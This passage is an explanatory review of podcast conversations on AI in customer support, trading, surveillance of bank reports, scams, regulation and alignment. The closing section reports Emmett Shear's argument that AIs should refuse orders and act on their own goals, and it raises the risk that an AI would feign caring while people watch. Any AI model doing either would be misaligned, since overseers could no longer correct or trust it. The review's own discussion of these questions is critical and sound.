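Agents had got further in customer support, where Traynor said they were already taking orders and issuing refunds. Intercom sells one called Fin. Traynor and McKenzie, who paid for university by answering customers' calls, blame bad support mostly on how companies organise it. In a start-up, the founders and engineers answer customers themselves and fix the fault at the same time. A larger company divides the work among departments with separate targets. If a customer can't get a feature to work because her plan doesn't include it, support may send her to an account manager, who sends her on to sales. The targets also do harm, because some staff will hang up on customers if managers judge a call centre by the average length of its calls. An airline once handed McKenzie a printed card saying that five was the only acceptable score in its passenger survey.

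Support staff also lack information. A bank may run dozens of poorly connected systems, and its representative sees perhaps three sentences about the caller. McKenzie reckons two of them may be true. If the screen doesn't show why an account is overdrawn, the representative guesses that a cheque bounced, and a customer who knows otherwise concludes that the bank is lying. Experienced staff could do better, but the job offers low pay and little chance of promotion, so good people leave. In some industries, annual turnover among support staff is 100%.

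Fin takes each question first. It uses the company's written policies, can look up the customer's records, and passes what it can't resolve to a person, with a suggested answer. The company can then add that person's answer to Fin's instructions so that nobody has to give it again. Long answers also become affordable, because a model can write a page of advice for almost nothing, whereas no company can let an employee spend a day advising a customer who pays $200 a month. The staff are left with the hardest cases. Traynor said companies need new specialists to maintain the AI, at salaries closer to an engineer's, though he acknowledged that support teams get smaller. An agent still can't supply missing information, such as why an account is overdrawn when the bank's systems don't show the reason.

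Some customers prefer AI support because it is quick and nobody judges them. Fin answers in six or seven seconds, while Traynor has seen companies reserve human support for their best customers and keep them waiting 37 minutes for it. At a payday lender that uses Fin, borrowers were more willing to admit that they might miss a payment. McKenzie added that software can follow a customer who mixes English and Spanish, or wait ten minutes for an elderly customer to explain, while a representative with 20 chats open and a timer running probably won't.

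These anecdotes come from a seller and an enthusiast, and Intercom's telephone product, Fin Voice, complicates them. When callers knew they had reached a machine, many just repeated "human". Fin Voice now asks callers to describe their problem without saying it is a machine. Traynor said the wording implies a person, so callers who answer may not have chosen to talk to a machine.

According to Traynor, Fin resolved 23% to 24% of questions when it launched in March 2023 and 67% by the time of the interview. Cheeky Pint's *Des Traynor on reinventing Intercom twice* reports one million resolutions a week. These are the vendor's numbers, and Traynor did not tell McKenzie what counts as resolved, which matters because a customer who gives up can look much like one who is satisfied.

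Even if Fin does resolve 67% of questions, it would not remove two-thirds of the work, because it resolves the easy ones and customers who get good answers ask more. Traynor tells clients who wonder what to do with their staff to stop hiring for a year and see how many leave. If many companies did that, jobs would disappear gradually, without mass redundancies.

### Trading

The Bank of England wanted to know how AI would affect trading, including whether it might lead many hedge funds to make the same decision at once. In *Talking to the Bank of England about systemic risk and systems engineering* (October 2025), McKenzie reported that people at the AI labs thought this a poor use of his time with officials. They wanted him to say that they were building the most important technology in history. Their evidence was that a model's errors in predicting text fall by a steady proportion with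 each tenfold increase in computing power, data or model size. They believed that a few more years of such increases would produce AI as capable as people, and perhaps far more capable. But the trend is in text prediction, so the claim about human-level AI is a further judgement, made by people who sell the technology. McKenzie passed on their message but called himself a sceptic by their standards. He expected AI to matter more than the internet, but would not say that it would transform human life forever within three years.

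In answer to the Bank's question, he said he expected firms to depend on three large labs, and often on whichever had the best model at the time. The Bank's staff had suggested that every hedge fund would train its own model. If the leading lab retrained its model and the new version undervalued gilts (UK government bonds), many firms could make the same mistake at once.

McKenzie also worried that the engineers who keep trading systems running could come to depend on AI coding tools. After six weeks with Claude Code, he found it hard to navigate his own code without it. If a trading system failed while such a tool was down, engineers might take longer to repair it, and an outage at one AI lab would slow engineers at many firms at once.

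The Bank's own officials have been calmer. Eight days before the episode appeared, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. According to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall said the risks to watch included herding, in which firms all trade the same way, and closer links between key sectors such as gilt trading. McKenzie's example describes one way herding could start.

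Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) had already examined how firms' use of AI models might threaten financial stability. Giving his personal views, Hall argued that trading algorithms need built-in limits and a kill switch in human hands, and that managers who choose a complex model over a simple one must answer for the consequences, according to Global Trading's article of the same title. These controls suit an algorithm that its owner can switch off, but they would help less in the outage McKenzie described, where engineers would be waiting for another company to restore the tool they need. The director of the UK's Systemic Risk Centre was more alarmed about speed, and told Harrison Moore in *AI Trading Risks "Swift and Vicious" Crises* (January 2026) that crises caused by AI trading could outpace central banks that lack the latest technology.

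### Running the models and powering them

Philip Kiely told McKenzie in *Inference engineering and the real-world deployment of LLMs* (March 2026) that he doubted companies would all rent their AI from a few labs. He expected many to use open or custom models as well, though he acknowledged that his employer, Baseten, profits if they do. He works on inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. One request to an agent can set off 50 or 100 calls to a model, so small savings add up. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next five to ten tokens and the large model checks them, which takes less computing than producing them. Companies can also replay past tasks to see whether a smaller, cheaper model now does them well enough. Kiely said that each time inference gets cheaper, customers buy substantially more of it. Stripe's data also suggest strong demand. The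 top AI companies on Stripe that had reached $30 million in annual revenue did so in about a year and a half, while comparable software companies in 2018 and 2019 had needed more than five years. But cheap AI can still be poor value. Kiely had LLMs proofread his book in 500-word pieces, but his human proofreader caught about four times as many errors.

All this computing needs electricity. In *AI, data centers, and power economics, with Azeem Azhar* (February 2025), McKenzie and Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, discussed the rush to build data centres and earlier booms in railways and telecommunications. In *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* (April 2025), Fist, of the think tank the Institute for Progress, expected a cluster for training one model to need at least 1 gigawatt by 2027, about the output of a very large nuclear plant. He expected about 5 gigawatts by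 2030, more than twelve times the roughly 400 megawatts he gave for the cluster that the AI company xAI had built in Memphis. Chips make up some 80% of a data centre's lifetime cost, so owners want power around the clock, but a new US transmission line takes about ten years to build. Fist therefore favoured building power plants beside the data centres, which can be in remote places when used for training because training needs little contact with the outside world.

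## Surveillance, government capacity and catastrophic risk

Governments can buy cheap AI cognition as easily as businesses can, and they already hold enormous collections of records that nobody has had time to read. McKenzie has spent his career in technology and does not consider himself much of a civil libertarian, but he used much of his summer 2026 conversation with Lovely to warn about surveillance.

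### Records that nobody had time to read

McKenzie argues that Americans have put up with these collections partly because no agency could read more than a little of them. Lovely said that retired intelligence officials had admitted they could not review even 1% of what they gathered. Analysts searched for keywords, transcribed many calls by hand and waited for translators. An LLM can translate and read all of it, and can tell a message about a plot from one about flowers for someone's mother. Perhaps one message in a thousand would still need a human translator. The agencies already have the records and the authority to hold them, so he expects surveillance to grow without another vote, much more money or anyone in government making it a priority.

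Machine reading also finds things that keyword searches miss. McKenzie believes that prosecutors who obtained a company's documents used to search them for swear words and the names of crimes and investigating agencies, then read the surrounding paragraphs. An LLM can read every page and pick out passages that reveal what someone knew or intended, whatever words they used. Lovely gave the example of GPT-4, by then an old model, finding employees of the energy company Enron discussing fraud through references to the Cookie Monster.

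AI can search old public statements as well as new ones. Communications departments closely script executives' television interviews but let them chat freely on podcasts, because few people will still be listening at minute 48. A podcast without a transcript used to be practically unsearchable, but McKenzie said that a journalist had recently transcribed all of Hillary Clinton's podcast for less than a dollar. When McKenzie asked a model to find every controversial thing he had ever said, it found a 2003 interview with his student newspaper that he had forgotten giving.

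Convenience matters too, because a database search takes seconds, while getting a warrant requires an investigator to write down reasons and persuade a judge. McKenzie, who is Catholic, said he makes some payments that hardly anyone but a Catholic would make. Americans of both parties would be outraged if the FBI sent agents into a Chicago parish to see who was there. An LLM with access to the right records could work out his religion without anyone entering a church, and he would never find out.

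Lovely pointed to the laws that make this possible. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act authorises much of the bulk collection, and agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get from commercial brokers. Section 702 was up for renewal, and some people wanted to add a warrant requirement and stop agencies from buying such data. McKenzie's prediction is therefore about what happens if Congress does nothing.

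### Suspicious activity reports

McKenzie's main example is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a US bank must file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about certain transactions. Innocent customers can end up in one. He said that FinCEN receives about 4 million a year and that nobody reads 99.99% of them. He asked why the government wouldn't read them all once a machine can. It could also ask the machine for everything the reports contain about one man, including which church he attends, inferred from his large cash donations. McKenzie thinks this would be most dangerous under a government with a list of enemies, because the reports describe many acts that are crimes but don't seem like crimes to most people.

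His count is roughly right. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million SARs, while *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives 4.1 million for the calendar year.

The 99.99% figure is an exaggeration. If it were true, officials would read fewer than 500 SARs a year. Yet FinCEN reports that investigators reviewed 16,172 financial reports, not all of them SARs, in 37 prosecutions nominated for its annual awards. According to the IRS (2026), teams in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to go through such reports and assign leads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that agencies accessed SARs about structuring (splitting up cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold) more than 450,000 times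 a year from 2019 to 2022. Agencies may not have read every report they accessed, since a user can download 5,000 at once.

A weaker version of the claim is probably true. Sources told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that most SARs are never read. Banks also file currency transaction reports for cash transactions above $10,000. GAO found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's own portal to access only 5.4% of the 167 million filed from 2014 to 2023.

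Having an AI model read every SAR would cost very little. If the average report is 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens, and the model costs $1 per million tokens, reading a year's 4.8 million reports would take 9.6 billion tokens and cost $9,600. Both the length and the price are assumptions, and a written verdict on each report would cost extra. Even if the reports were ten times as long and the model ten times as expensive, reading them would cost less than $1 million a year. On the original assumptions, 20 years of reports at the present rate would cost about $192,000.

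Acting on the results would cost far more. If the model flagged 1% of the reports, investigators would have 48,000 leads a year. McKenzie reckons that when the federal government set the system up, it could manage only about 100 complex prosecutions a year. A shortage of investigators and prosecutors would still protect most people from being charged, but a machine could write a file on each of them, and the shortage would do little to help anyone an official had already singled out.

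### A million searches

McKenzie also said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents search this financial data a million times a year. The figure comes from *The Currency Transaction Report*, an article in ICE's own magazine that mentions "approximately 1 million record checks" a year. The article is about 20 years old, and its figure understates how often the government now searches the data. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches by all agencies, including 3.9 million by IRS criminal investigators.

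Federal agencies with their own integrated access to the data made about 96% of the searches in 2025. According to GAO, these agencies can download the reports and combine them with their own databases for more complex analysis. They must log who looks at what, but FinCEN does not track how they use the downloaded data. This supports McKenzie's view that machine reading could spread without a new law. One possible remedy is for FinCEN to write limits on machine reading into the agreements that give agencies access.

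In the host's notes, McKenzie corrected several of his remarks, though none of the corrections affects his main point. He had told Lovely that the ICE article says innocent people have nothing to hide, but it says that people doing legitimate business "have no reason to avoid the filing of CTRs", or currency transaction reports. He had also said that the National Security Agency recorded all unencrypted internet traffic for years. His note says that even the documents leaked by Edward Snowden did not establish how much it kept, only that it was a lot. Finally, he had credited Anthropic with drawing attention to a report on identifying everyone at a demonstration from street cameras, when a senior employee had done so.

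### Complaints and scams

LLMs also help people with a grievance against a large institution, for example by writing letters in McKenzie's style. He described to Lovely a customer whose bank has mishandled an electronic payment. The customer writes a professional letter citing Regulation E, the federal rule on such payments, counts the days until the bank's deadline, and then writes again to say what the bank now owes. (McKenzie gave the deadline as 30 days but noted that this was a simplification.) He urged people on the left to see this as something they have long wanted, because a shortage of skilled help has kept many people from getting what they are already legally entitled to. Lovely mentioned tools that help tenants deal with bad landlords, and Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst who used Claude Code to build public databases about labour disputes.

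McKenzie warns that offices could be overwhelmed if everyone does this, a point he credits to Dave Guarino, a technologist who has worked on public benefits. Guarino uses the term "adversarial touchpoints" for the places where people can contest an official decision and the government has to respond. If an office built for 1,000 complaints a month received 100,000 and still handled only 1,000, that month alone would create a backlog of more than eight years. People with urgent cases, including those who had written their own letters, would wait behind everyone else.

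AI companies can't easily prevent LLM-written letters from overwhelming government offices. McKenzie told Yatharth that most people would want a model to refuse to take part in a campaign to overwhelm an office. But hardly anyone would want it to refuse to help a grandmother in Kansas write a letter because her bank is wrongly foreclosing on her house, and enough letters like hers would overwhelm the office too. If the office rejected computer-written complaints, people could get around the rule by reviewing and sending each one themselves. The office could use LLMs to sort the letters, but many procedures guarantee a person's attention, so it would also need more staff or new rules.

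Cheap AI also helps scammers. Most people have been safe from skilled attackers because robbing them was not worth the effort. McKenzie said that North Korea has concentrated on Bitcoin exchanges, where one theft can bring in a billion dollars, but would also take $500 at a time from ordinary people if machines did all the work. Scammers also need convincing websites. When they reused the same design, companies such as Google could learn to recognise and block it, but a new design now costs almost nothing. AI companies are working on the problem, but people can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

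Lovely had recently received a scam message from the hijacked account of someone he knew. He believed Claude had made the linked website, because it resembled one Claude had made for him. He also said that fraud had roughly tripled, but gave no source or period. Victims often don't get their money back. People and businesses reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's recovery programme in fiscal year 2025. The programme's partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million.

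### Whether the government can regulate AI

McKenzie doubts that the US government has enough state capacity to regulate AI well. State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem and carry out its decisions. He said the people who wrote the rules for railways could explain how a locomotive works and how the freight business makes money. He sees people in Washington who want to regulate AI but don't believe it amounts to much, and who won't go to AI conferences because that would mean mixing with the enemy. He had described the same weakness to Yatharth. Congressional aides in their twenties draft a law, officials turn it into regulations and then into a request for bids, and a contractor's programmers write the software that citizens deal with. The people who set the policy never talk to those programmers or to the citizens.

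He also distrusts the motives of many would-be regulators. Some, he said, would like to kill AI, know they can't, and settle for strangling it. He argued that someone who cared mainly about child exploitation would look for rules that cut it by 80% and kept the technology's benefits, but he thinks many critics only want a way to attack the industry. He didn't name any of them, and people who dislike an industry can still propose good rules for it.

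McKenzie also complains that officials of both parties have preferred to pressure technology companies privately, because they would have to state openly what they want if they passed a law. At the end of 2025, he described this as an attempt to make the companies an arm of the government, as he thinks the financial industry already is.

Lovely replied that politicians have never been experts in everything they regulate, so they hold hearings, call experts and commission reports. He said nuclear power is very safe even though the politicians who regulated it did not understand fission very well. He also cited Mark MacCarthy's book *Regulating Digital Industries*, which describes how the United States spent almost 150 years creating expert agencies for new industries. Software never got one because it arrived in the 1970s, just as deregulation began. Lovely wants expertise in government too,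 but thinks an agency can provide it.

Nuclear power only partly supports his argument. McKenzie thinks society more or less gave it up after a small number of accidents, and that this did humanity great harm. In a note, he repeated a joke that if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had aimed to stop the industry, it could have spent 40 years doing much the same things. The history does show that a government can make a technology safe when its politicians don't understand the physics, but McKenzie doubts that it can also preserve most of the benefits.

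The two men disagree most about the race to build human-level AI. Lovely wants to stop it because he considers it dangerous and because the public never agreed to it. He would let the companies resume if they won public support and showed that what they were building was safe enough. Meanwhile, he would like many more specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. McKenzie objects that the same knowledge of proteins could help someone make a biological weapon, so specialised tools need safeguards too. He would rather debate each use of AI separately. He is not sure that anyone can still turn AI off, and he thinks that doing so would also cause harm, as abandoning medicine after the thalidomide disaster would have done.

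### Slightly more than zero

Lovely's case for stopping depends partly on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. He had written in the magazine *Jacobin* about a three-sided dispute. One group believes that human-level AI may be close and could kill everyone, another wants to build it as fast as possible, and a third regards talk of extinction as a distraction from harms AI already causes, such as bias. Lovely said later research had undercut the third group's complaint, because people who saw arguments about extinction became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. McKenzie finds this natural, because anyone who decides AI is powerful will expect it to make the smaller harms worse too.

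McKenzie wrote in a note that he has "slightly more than zero worry" that AI will cause human extinction in the near term, and a similar level of worry about a nuclear war that AI did little to cause. He thinks society should spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on the risk from AI, roughly what it spends on keeping nuclear weapons under control. He said this was 1,000 to 10,000 times the current amount.

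Such a large sum can make sense even to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. If $100 billion lowered the chance that 8 billion people die by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. But the spending makes sense only if it lowers the risk.

His comparison with current spending is too imprecise to check. It could mean $1 million ($10 billion divided by 10,000) or $500 million ($500 billion divided by 1,000). He cited no estimate, and did not say whether he meant annual spending or whether he counted the AI companies' own safety teams, which could change the answer a great deal.

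### Emmett Shear's organic alignment

It is also unclear what the money should fund. Much of the research is on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people want or what is good for them. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI and now runs the alignment company Softmax, thinks most of the field is making a mistake. He explained why in *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, which he and McKenzie recorded in July 2025 and released that September.

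Shear argues that alignment always means alignment with someone or something. In his view, most companies are building "systems of control" that make an AI obey its user or a set of rules. An AI that does whatever its user wants will help a terrorist make nerve gas. An AI that follows rules will fail when the rules don't fit the situation, just as employees who do exactly what they are told can bring a company to a halt. Whoever writes the rules also gains power over everyone else. Shear trusts American soldiers partly because he thinks most of them care more about their country than about the chain of command, and he wants AI systems that could refuse a bad order for a similar reason.

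His alternative, organic alignment, is modelled on living things. The cells in a body mostly do their jobs, and Shear says this is because each one acts as if it cares about the whole. The immune system deals with the exceptions, as the police do in society. A cell does not know it belongs to anything. A dog knows it belongs to a pack, but only people can consider which groups to belong to and choose to stay. Shear thinks a safe AI would need at least this human ability. It would understand itself as part of humanity and want to remain so.

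He imagines hundreds of millions or billions of AIs, each learning among particular people and coming to care about them, and through them about the wider society. People would have to treat the AIs as members of the group, because an AI treated as a slave would correctly conclude that it did not belong. The AIs would also have to keep learning, since families and countries change, but today's models stop learning once their training ends.

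McKenzie almost immediately raised cancer, which occurs when a cell stops serving the body. Shear answered that cancer is the exception, and that many damaged cells kill themselves before they become cancerous. He said that if one AI went bad, many others would be there to deal with it. McKenzie later said that people at the conference where they spoke expected to have perhaps three years, perhaps 15, to solve a problem on the scale of inventing government or education. He asked how anyone could do that in time. Shear described what an aligned AI would be like but gave no timetable.

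McKenzie also asked whether alignment might build the opinions of San Francisco into everyone's infrastructure. Shear agreed this was a danger and said it was one reason he opposed systems of control. When McKenzie asked how much of the work was for engineers and how much for regulators, Shear said it was almost entirely engineering. He would accept a law that limited how powerful AI tools could become and banned central control over them, mainly to buy time.

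The main objection is that Shear would give AIs more independence before anyone knows how to make them care. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce cooperative cells, and cancer still kills people. Shear's reply about cancer works only if the other AIs notice the bad one in time and are strong enough to stop it. Many safety researchers want to keep AIs from acting on their own goals, whereas Shear says it is crucial that they do. He also holds that an AI that seems to care under close examination does care, but an AI with other aims might have good reason to pretend to care while people are watching.

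Shear admits that the engineering problem is unsolved, because nobody knows how to keep a model learning indefinitely. Eventually it forgets what it knew or gets stuck making the same prediction. He compares this to ageing and proposes that each AI produce a successor before it declines. People would then have to raise every new generation of AIs to care about humans.

McKenzie was less worried than many people in that community about AI becoming a new form of life. He expected it to be "only as important as the internet", which is still a very large claim by his standards.
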